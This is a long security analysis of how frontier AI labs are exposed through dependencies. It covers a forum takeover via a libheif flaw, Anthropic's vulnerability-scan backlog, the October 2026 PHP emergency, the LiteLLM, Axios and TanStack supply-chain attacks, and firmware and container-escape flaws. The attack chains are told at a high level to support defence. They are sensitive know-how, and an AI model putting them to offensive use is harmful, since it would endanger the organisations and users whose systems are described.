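OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September and has commented only briefly in public on the intrusion. It says that it resolved the problems. In a comment added to the researchers' timeline, it says that the bounty programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) also quotes this statement about the award.

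OpenAI has a good reason for such an exclusion, since it cannot freely invite strangers to attack another company's servers. But the exclusion also meant that researchers who followed the rules would get no reward for testing a site that accepted OpenAI logins. Trent argues that the payment was tiny compared with what a malicious buyer might have offered for the same access. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, though it is unclear what this finding would earn under the new terms.

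OpenAI has also begun to pay more attention to the connections between its systems and those of other companies. On 2 November it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to attack its defenses alongside its own staff. Four days later it announced a partnership with Hacktron itself, which covers connections between OpenAI's systems and third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). This use of AI suits the case better than code auditing does, because testers who try to get from one system to another can find a weakness that neither system's code shows by itself.

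### The same library at other companies

After the forum, the researchers asked how many other products decode images with libheif. They spent months on the question and named the project after the image format. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular website-building tools among the affected products. Few of these companies chose the library directly. It usually came with another image tool or a ready-made software package, as it had at Discourse.

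The team used Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and typically needed one to three days to get from a first probe to running code on a new target. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. 李 observed in September that technical details and confirmation from the companies mostly concerned the OpenAI case. However, GitHub and Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, have each published a security fix.

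The investigation also shows that the missing backport was only part of the problem. A forum running 1.22.0, the release that fixed the flaw used against OpenAI, would still have had other flaws. The affected releases run from 1.19 to 1.23, and Hacktron recommends version 1.23.2 or later. It expects more flaws to turn up because the format is complicated and the decoders change quickly, so it advises companies to decode these images only where they need to and to isolate the decoding process.

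Vercel chose the first option. It stopped processing images in AVIF, a related format, on the sites it hosts, and its updated software passes them on unchanged. This protects its customers from undiscovered flaws in the decoder.

The researchers uploaded thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them, but they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. Cornelißen advises companies to track how often their image processing crashes, which they can do without reading the library's code.

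## Flaws in open-source software the lab cannot fix itself

For open-source software, a lab can answer yes to most of the four questions. Its agents can read the code, the flaws are in that code, and the licence lets anyone change it. But other people, many of them volunteers, maintain the official version, and a fix usually passes through several organisations before it protects a running server. The lab can skip some of these steps by changing its own copy, but that takes a lot of work and doesn't fix the copies its suppliers run.

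### How a flaw travels to a lab's server

Engineers use the word upstream for the project that maintains a piece of software and issues its fixes. Suppose a programmer upstream makes a mistake in a library that unpacks compressed files. A distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, which assembles thousands of programs into a working Linux system, includes the flawed release and may ship it for years. Someone else uses that system as the base of a container image, a file that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. The lab's engineers, who never chose the library and may not know it is there, add their own code to the image and run copies of it on hundreds of machines.

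The fix has to pass through the same steps to reach the lab. The upstream maintainers may not write one, or may release it without mentioning security, as happened with libheif. The distribution may not backport it. The publisher of the container image may rebuild the image only once a month. The lab may have pinned its own image to an exact older version to keep experiments repeatable, in which case it won't get the fix until an engineer edits the version number. Even after the new file is on a server's disk, a running program keeps using the old code until someone restarts it. Some Python packages also include their own compiled copies of libraries, which an operating system update does not change.

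Anthropic says the more than 1,000 open-source projects it has scanned support much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure. The flaws it has since made public include several in software common in large data centres. Two flaws in the Linux kernel let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. One in runc, a program that starts containers, let a container image write to files on the host machine. Another in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, let a virtual machine corrupt memory on its host. A lab may rely on these programs to confine untrusted code, including code its models write.

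### What happened to the flaws Anthropic found

The table shows how far the findings from the scan had got by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model reported | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | 28.2% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 68.9% |

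Reviewers had not yet reached most of the flaws that the model considered serious.

By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6.1%). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (12.4%).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Maintainers also have too much to do. Some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

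The 90-day period now explains less of the lack of patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports probably didn't need one. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so an unknown number are false alarms or trivial, and the true patching rate for real flaws is higher than 12.4%. Most of the reports are reaching maintainers, who have replied to 3,635 of them, but at least 3,000 of those with a reply have no known patch.

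In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that between July and mid-October the security team of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or were not vulnerabilities. Ruling out a false crash report takes the team as long as confirming a real bug. An OpenAI model helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch.

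Anthropic has its own backlog of candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that sign up. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, adds that the reports come with proposed fixes. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do all the checking.

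VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the programme since April and is unimpressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of findings, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 reports from OSS Scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

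Part of this criticism comes from misreading the data, as Cornelißen (2026) also concludes in *Glasswing*. The ledger includes a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. This is probably why it lists 217 fixes while the dashboard shows 629. VulnCheck also interprets the duplicates as flaws that other people found first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as repeats of the company's own findings.

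Other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix. In an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its pace up to then. By November the backlog had grown, because Anthropic had added almost 15,000 candidates and only about 3,500 reports.

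Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders have to take the results on trust. This is hard to avoid while so many of the flaws are unpatched, because publishing the details would help attackers.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Anthropic's auditing product, Claude Security, patched about 700 flaws a week in its first three weeks. Open-source maintainers patched about 23 Anthropic-reported flaws a week between May and November. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has not said how many customers took part or how serious their flaws were. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that many fixes in the company's own systems, though "issues" may include much besides flaws in code.

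### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of websites needed the update. Even a frontier lab that writes little PHP may have some in a public website, an internal wiki or a supplier's product.

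PHP's developers saw signs of one such flaw in 2024, when nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that PHP could run out of memory at the wrong moment and then treat half-finished data as valid. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and the few developers who knew this part of the code had other duties. The foundation calls the delay in fixing the flaw "a structural failure".

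On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. The matching dates suggest that a serious flaw is unlikely to stay known to only one finder for long. Researchers at Wiz, another security firm that reported the problem, wrote in a blog post quoted by Krebs that building an exploit had been close to the limit of what people could do, and that AI models made it much easier. Everyone at the foundation who worked on security made the fix their top priority, but it still took ten weeks.

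The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online two days before the planned release, so PHP brought the release forward. According to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, the foundation blames Chainguard, a supplier of container images, for breaking the embargo. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, before the leak.

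Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline until they could install the update, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The Wikimedia Foundation closed supporting services and warned that its wikis might fail too, as EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports. Cloudflare had begun to filter out suspicious requests about ten hours before the patches appeared. The filters helped, but Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, reports that somebody got past them when Cloudflare invited the public to try.

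After the release, the fix still had to reach servers. Most administrators install ready-made packages, and EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) credits a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, with preparing some of them. It was also hard to tell which servers were safe. In *PHP2Shell*, sonic0002 (2026) explains that Ubuntu backported the fix but kept the old version number, so a simple scanner would flag a patched server as vulnerable. Conversely, an updated server could still be vulnerable if nobody had restarted its old processes. On 26 October, CISA listed the flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them, compared with the 21 days in RAND's SL2 benchmark.

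Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports only limited attacks. But the closures and rapid patching may be why so little happened, so the limited attacks don't settle whether the industry overreacted. An unpatched server was certainly in danger. Deniz mentions one that a researcher broke into in about 19 hours to win $2,000 in Bitcoin.

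A lab has good reason to install patches quickly. Attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after it issued an emergency patch on 17 July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). But a patch can also do damage. In March, the hosting company Liquid Web sent some customers a malformed security update that stopped their web servers from starting. Pingoru's *Liquid Web incident* (2026) records an outage of two hours and ten minutes. Another host, NYHost, warned customers that its updated PHP would cause errors on sites with years-old scripts. At a lab, a bad update could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. Installing each update on a few machines first, with the old version ready to restore, limits the damage but gives attackers a little more time.

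### Choosing a remedy

Before a lab can respond to a flaw, it has to know where the affected software is running. The lab should build its list of dependencies from the images and machines in use, because the list in the source repository leaves out software included in the base image. Deniz says that his team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours largely because it already had an inventory showing which servers ran which version of PHP. His point is sound, although he is promoting the tool that provided the inventory.

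The lab then has to find out whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. A library may contain a dangerous function that the lab's programs never call, or call only with data from trusted staff. The answer also depends on the setup. The out-of-memory attack worked before any of the site's own code ran with one common way of connecting PHP to a web server, but researchers confirmed an attack only through the site's code with another. The second PHP flaw was reachable through an upload-tracking feature that is on by default, even if the site's programmers never use it. An agent that read only the site's code would have wrongly concluded that the site was safe, so it should also have the settings and a running copy to attack.

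If the code is reachable and upstream has a fix, updating is usually the best choice. Many other users run the same version and report its problems, and the lab has nothing extra to maintain. But updates also bring other changes. After the PHP fix, for example, a process that goes too far over its memory limit stops without the usual error message, which could puzzle an engineer who had not read the notes.

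A backport changes less than an upgrade, so it suits a lab whose programs depend on an old version. PHP's developers published small backports for three versions they no longer support. However, someone has to notice each relevant fix, and adapting it gets harder as the old and new versions diverge. AI models can help find missing fixes. Opus 4.8 found the libheif flaw by identifying a fix that an installed copy lacked. A lab could regularly check all its installed software against newer fixes in the same way.

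Sandboxing also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. It takes engineering work and may slow the program down. The software that isolates the program also needs patches, as the flaws in runc, Firecracker and the Linux kernel show. Replacing the dependency makes sense when its maintainers cannot keep up or when the lab uses only a small part of it. An AI model can do much of the rewriting, but the new code has had less testing and may contain new flaws.

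The quickest remedy is to switch off the vulnerable software or feature. In April 2026 attackers were exploiting a login flaw in cPanel, a control panel for websites, before a patch existed. Webhosting.today's *cpanel had an authentication bypass exploits were already in the wild* (2026) reports that hosting companies blocked access to the panel across their networks within hours of the announcement, which left customers unable to use it in the meantime. Switching off a single feature is less disruptive but may leave other ways in. PHP's developers, for example, recommended disabling the upload tracker but warned that this was not a complete fix.

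A lab can combine these measures, for instance by disabling a feature on the first day and updating once the new version has passed its tests. If the project's maintainers have no fix and the lab cannot do without the software, it can write its own patch and keep a private copy of the patched software.

### How far private patches help

A lab can fix most open-source flaws in software it builds and runs itself, because the licence allows private patches and a frontier developer has money, skilled engineers and models that can write them. For such software, "cannot fix" may just mean that nobody has paid for the work. The task is also easier for a lab than for the upstream developers. PHP's developers hesitated because a fix might break programs all over the world, whereas a lab only has to keep its own programs working and can delete a feature it doesn't use.

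Models make patches easy to write, but the lab still has to test them and take responsibility for the result. Most of the work comes after the first patch, because engineers have to reapply and retest it with each new version until the upstream maintainers adopt a fix. Engineers may also misunderstand the code and patch the exploit instead of its cause. A lab can manage this for a few important programs but may not be able to for all of them. Anthropic has reported about seven flaws per project on average. At that rate, a lab with 500 dependencies would have more than 3,500 reports to sort through, though many would concern code that no attacker can reach.

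The lab also has to know that the flaw exists. Anthropic has reported nearly 4,500 flaws for which it knows of no patch, and it could protect its own servers against them now. Other labs have to find the same flaws themselves or wait for disclosure. That wait may get shorter from January 2027, when Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes. A shorter period would also leave maintainers and distributions less time to deliver a fix before attackers can read the details. A lab that finds a flaw first should normally report it upstream as well as patching its own copy. Otherwise it has to maintain the patch indefinitely, and its suppliers remain exposed.

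A private patch doesn't help when someone else runs the software, as Discourse did for OpenAI's forum. Many commercial products also contain compiled open-source libraries, and customers usually have to wait for the vendor to update the product, even when the fix has been public for months.

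## Malicious updates to trusted packages and build tools

The flaws in libheif and PHP were accidental and took too long to fix. An attacker can also add harmful code to trusted software by taking over a maintainer's account or a build tool and publishing a new version under the usual name. Companies that update promptly, as they should to fix accidental flaws, then get the harmful version first.

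Auditing the lab's own code doesn't prevent malicious package updates, because the lab's code is sound and an audit doesn't cover package versions published after it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at SafeDep in which an author publishes a harmless script that installs a package without specifying a version. After reviewers approve the script, the author publishes a malicious version of the package, and the script installs it the next time it runs.

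A package is a program or library that is ready to install. Python developers get most of theirs from PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript developers use a similar service called npm. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware on the index comes in new packages, often with names that resemble those of popular packages. A hijacked existing package is more dangerous because thousands of automated systems already install it.

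### How a security scanner led to stolen cloud keys

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use more than 100 language models through one interface. Machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had already affected npm and two security companies, Aqua Security and Checkmarx.

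*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives LiteLLM's own explanation of what went wrong. The project's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the poisoned version. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. The poisoned scanner could therefore read those keys and send them to the attackers.

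On 24 March the attackers used the keys to upload two harmful versions directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), so an agent auditing that code would have missed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* highlights this mismatch between a project's source and the package that users install.

The harmful versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. The second version also contained a file that ran whenever Python started. According to Integrity360, a bug made this file start copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then discovered the attack. Malware without such a bug might have stayed hidden longer.

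Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. PyPI, which runs the index and has the records, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Users downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified the version of every package.

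### Who was affected

In August, the security firm CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that may have been affected, along with 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) names Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce among them. It adds that CloudSEK reconstructed the figures and that they still need independent verification. The pipeline count is more than three times PyPI's download count. One download can supply many pipelines from a shared copy, but the pipeline count is better read as possible exposure than confirmed theft.

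Some of the theft is certain. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, released a 153 GB archive of stolen material. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the keys and found they still worked nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them. CloudSEK also cites a July FBI warning that the attackers' associates would probably use stolen credentials long after the intrusion.

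Mercor, a contractor that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and that the breach exposed training methods as well as personal data. If training methods were exposed, a lab could have lost research secrets without installing LiteLLM itself.

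### Attacks that reached OpenAI and Mistral directly

A week after the LiteLLM attack, someone hijacked the npm account of a maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published malicious versions of it. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the certificate could have used it to make malware look like ChatGPT.

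OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update. It blamed a misconfigured process that relied on a label that can be moved to new code and set no minimum age for new packages.

OpenAI then began introducing a minimum package age across the company. It had not finished by 11 May, when the self-spreading attack Mini Shai-Hulud hit TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on this attack counts more than 170 poisoned npm packages. Two OpenAI employees' devices installed one of these packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that these devices did not yet have the new setting, which would have blocked the download. The malware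 stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for several platforms, so OpenAI replaced its certificates for the second time in two months. It found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or used the stolen credentials.

The same attack published harmful versions of packages from Mistral, the French AI developer, on npm and PyPI. Mistral (2026) traced them to one developer's device. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version stole credentials from Linux machines. Mistral found no effect on its own infrastructure, though customers who installed the update were at risk.

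AI auditing could have helped with one part of this, because missing version numbers and long-lived keys are visible in a build system's configuration files. LiteLLM now checks for them with zizmor, a conventional program. By March, OpenAI's auditing agent had been running across the company's internal code for months, but OpenAI has not said whether the agent examined the signing process.

### How a lab can keep a bad release out

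The first step is to pin everything the lab installs to an exact version. A lock file lists each package's version together with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not enough. Build tools should be pinned too, since the malicious versions of Trivy at LiteLLM and Axios at OpenAI were both installed through references that could change. But the lab has to update eventually, so it also needs rules for accepting new versions.

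A waiting period makes the installer ignore versions younger than a set age, which gives other people time to discover a bad one. GitHub added this option to Dependabot, its tool for automatic updates, in July 2025, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). The setting has to cover laptops as well as servers, as the TanStack attack showed. A lab can enforce it everywhere by letting machines install only from an internal copy of the package index. The lab must clean that copy after an attack, because it may still hold a version that PyPI or npm has removed.

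The lab can also require a signed build record, which identifies the source code and build process that produced a package. The malicious LiteLLM versions released in March would have failed this check, because the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process. The TanStack packages would probably have passed, because the attackers took over TanStack's legitimate release system in the middle of a build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*.

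If a bad package gets through, isolation limits what it can steal. After March, LiteLLM began to separate testing, security scans and publishing, so that a poisoned scanner would no longer run in the same environment as the publishing keys. It also switched to short-lived keys that the build system receives for a single release. A lab can do the same with its own builds and keep signing certificates away from any step that runs third-party code.

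LiteLLM had adopted much of this by October, when attackers hijacked it again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that an employee accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing it but forgot to cancel the key. On 10 October the attackers used the key to get into an internal system for running AI agents, where they found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave them control of every repository, which they used to steal two engineers' tokens.

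LiteLLM normally required a second approval for each release, from an account tied to a device in its office. A few days before the attack, it had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish urgent fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

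PyPI froze the release after 1 hour and 43 minutes, and LiteLLM took almost another hour to remove the container images. Users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that had installed the package therefore had only a few hours to cancel its keys. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

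A signature or build record shows that a package came from the expected process, but in October the attacker controlled that process. Users who pinned their package versions or waited a day before installing new releases would still have avoided the malicious one.

### How long to wait

If the lab accepts only package versions at least W hours old, it avoids any bad release that the package index removes within W hours of publication. If removal takes H hours, where H is greater than W, the lab's machines can install the release for H − W hours.

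The same delay is risky when the new version is an urgent fix. If attackers start using the flaw A hours after the fix comes out, a lab that could have updated at once is open to attack for W − A hours. The table uses 1.5 hours for A, roughly the time attackers needed after the WordPress patch in July. Its first example of a bad release is Telnyx, a package for telephone services that TeamPCP hijacked three days after LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The second example is a hypothetical release that goes undetected for five days.

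| Waiting period | Time in which the lab could install Telnyx | Time in which it could install the five-day release | Time open to attack while waiting for an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 hours | 120 hours | None |
| 4 hours | None | 116 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 day | None | 96 hours | 22.5 hours |
| 3 days | None | 48 hours | 70.5 hours |
| 7 days | None | None | 166.5 hours |

A four-hour waiting period would have been enough for all the attacks here with a published removal time. The malicious Axios versions were up for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine, and the malicious Mistral npm packages for 3 hours and 8 minutes, based on times in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735* (2026). But these attacks hit popular packages and people noticed them quickly. A quieter attack may take days to discover, so a longer wait is safer. PyPI uses three days as its example.

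Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem. If every company waited three days, fewer machines would crash or behave oddly in the first hours, so a bad release might go unnoticed for longer. This is a real drawback, but researchers already scan new packages as they appear, without needing a company to install them first.

Urgent fixes need an exception to the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip it for security updates by default. The lab should base the exception on a security advisory it has checked, not on the release's own description, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix. The lab can then inspect the changes closely before installing them. With this exception, delaying ordinary updates by several days does little harm.

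### How well automated inspection works

An AI model could inspect every new version before the lab accepts it. The best available evidence comes from detectors that researchers ran on real PyPI uploads, though the results cover all kinds of malicious packages, not just hijacked ones.

*MalGuard* (2025) tested a detector on all 64,348 packages the researchers collected from PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Two of the researchers reviewed the 144 packages it flagged, with a security expert as a second check, and confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that used suspicious functions harmlessly, and six were pranks.

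*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports two 37-day trials of a detector for malicious packages. In the first, which covered 91,949 PyPI packages, the researchers set the detector to produce very few false alarms. Each day it found 2.48 malicious packages on average and raised about two false alarms. The second trial covered 1,596 packages used by a large software company. The detector was set to be much more sensitive, with a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, but the security team still had only 1.24 false alarms a day to examine. A lab also uses far fewer packages than PyPI publishes, so it too can use a more sensitive setting.

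These trials show that most alarms were correct and that there were few enough false ones for people to handle. But nobody knows how many of the unflagged packages were malicious, so the trials don't establish a detection rate (the share of all malicious packages that the detector catches), and a lab can't assume that an unflagged version is safe.

Evidence on language models is weaker. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which models often raised false alarms and gave different answers on different runs. Current models are much stronger and may do better.

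A hijacked update should also be easier to judge than an unknown package, because an agent can compare it with the previous version and the public source. In March, this comparison would have revealed code in the LiteLLM package that was missing from its repository. The Axios attackers put their malware in a separate package that the new version installed, so an agent also has to inspect any new dependencies. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the release system took its code from a malicious repository, so an agent would have had to compare the package with the project's real source, not the one the release system used.

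Attackers may target the inspecting agent itself. They used Trivy, also a security tool, to get LiteLLM's keys because it ran in the same environment as the keys. A lab should therefore run the inspection on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

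## Closed firmware, accelerator drivers and hardware

A lab can inspect a package before installing it, but the lowest layers of the server that runs it come from the manufacturers, often as compiled files without source code. An intruder who controls one of these layers can usually read or change what runs above it, including model weights in an accelerator's memory. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder.

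AI models now do much of the work of analysing compiled programs, which only a few specialists could once do, so an audit can cover more of these layers than people often suggest. The lab's bigger problem is that it usually can't fix the flaws the models find.

### What lies beneath the lab's code

A typical AI server has one or two ordinary processors, which run the operating system, and several accelerators, which do the model's calculations. A driver lets the operating system send work to the accelerators, and container tools give each job access to them. Network cards connect the server to the others in the cluster. Boot firmware prepares the hardware and loads the operating system.

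The management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, software and network connection. Engineers use it to remotely restart a crashed server or install firmware, and it works even when the server is off.

The table describes servers with NVIDIA accelerators.

| Layer | Who holds the source | Who can issue a fix | What control of it would give an attacker |
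|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Weights and data on the chip, and the means to corrupt results |
| Accelerator driver | NVIDIA, which publishes the part that runs in the Linux kernel | NVIDIA, or the lab for the published part | The operating system and every job on the server |
| Container tools | Anyone, since NVIDIA publishes them | NVIDIA, or the lab | A way out of one job's container into the host machine |
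| Network card firmware | The card's maker | The card's maker | Traffic between servers, and possibly the server's memory |
| Boot firmware | The server maker and its supplier, who often build on public code | The server maker | Control before the operating system starts |
| Management controller | The server maker and its supplier, or anyone if it runs the open-source OpenBMC | The server maker, often after its supplier | The server's power, settings and firmware |

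Google designs its own accelerators, so its lab depends less on outsiders. A lab that rents servers relies on the cloud company to install many of these fixes.

### Management controllers and boot firmware

In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium reported that anyone who could reach certain management controllers could get in without a password. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, software that AMI supplies to many server makers, and it has the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could exploit it over the network or from the server's own operating system, and then control the server, install altered firmware or permanently disable parts of the motherboard. The Stack names Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the affected makers and reports that CISA has confirmed real attacks, apparently a first for this kind of firmware.

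The flaw resembled one of two that Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023, as SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports. AI models are well suited to looking for variants of a known flaw, so an AI audit of MegaRAC after 2023 might have found this one. AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, according to Greenbone, a maker of vulnerability scanners, but customers had to get them through the company that built their server. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* says that installing the update requires downtime and testing, and warns against relying on isolation alone.

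In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. A month later, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced that runZero had also found critical login flaws in OpenBMC, even though its source code is public. NVIDIA's own security researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits for them, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

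AI has already found a serious flaw in boot firmware. *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google discovered it in EDK II, the public code that many manufacturers base their boot firmware on. The flaw affects servers that start up over the network, a common way to install many machines at once. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an October report on what is probably the same flaw. That report rates the flaw's severity at 9.5 and says most of the world's server vendors use the firmware.

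The models could read EDK II because its source is public. But fixing the public code doesn't protect a server until the manufacturer has built, signed and released new firmware for that server, and the owner has installed it. The same delay exists with libheif, except that here the lab can't shorten it by building its own copy of the firmware.

### A way out of the container

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use accelerators. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a malicious container escape and take full control of the host machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to how the toolkit handled the small programs that run while a container starts. The Hacker News (2025) rates its severity 9.0.

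To exploit a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an attacker needed permission to run a container image on the server, and a cloud company gives every customer that permission. The exploit took three lines of instructions and a malicious library, and it could expose other customers' proprietary AI models, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. Inside a lab, an attacker could run the same exploit through a researcher's hijacked account or a poisoned image.

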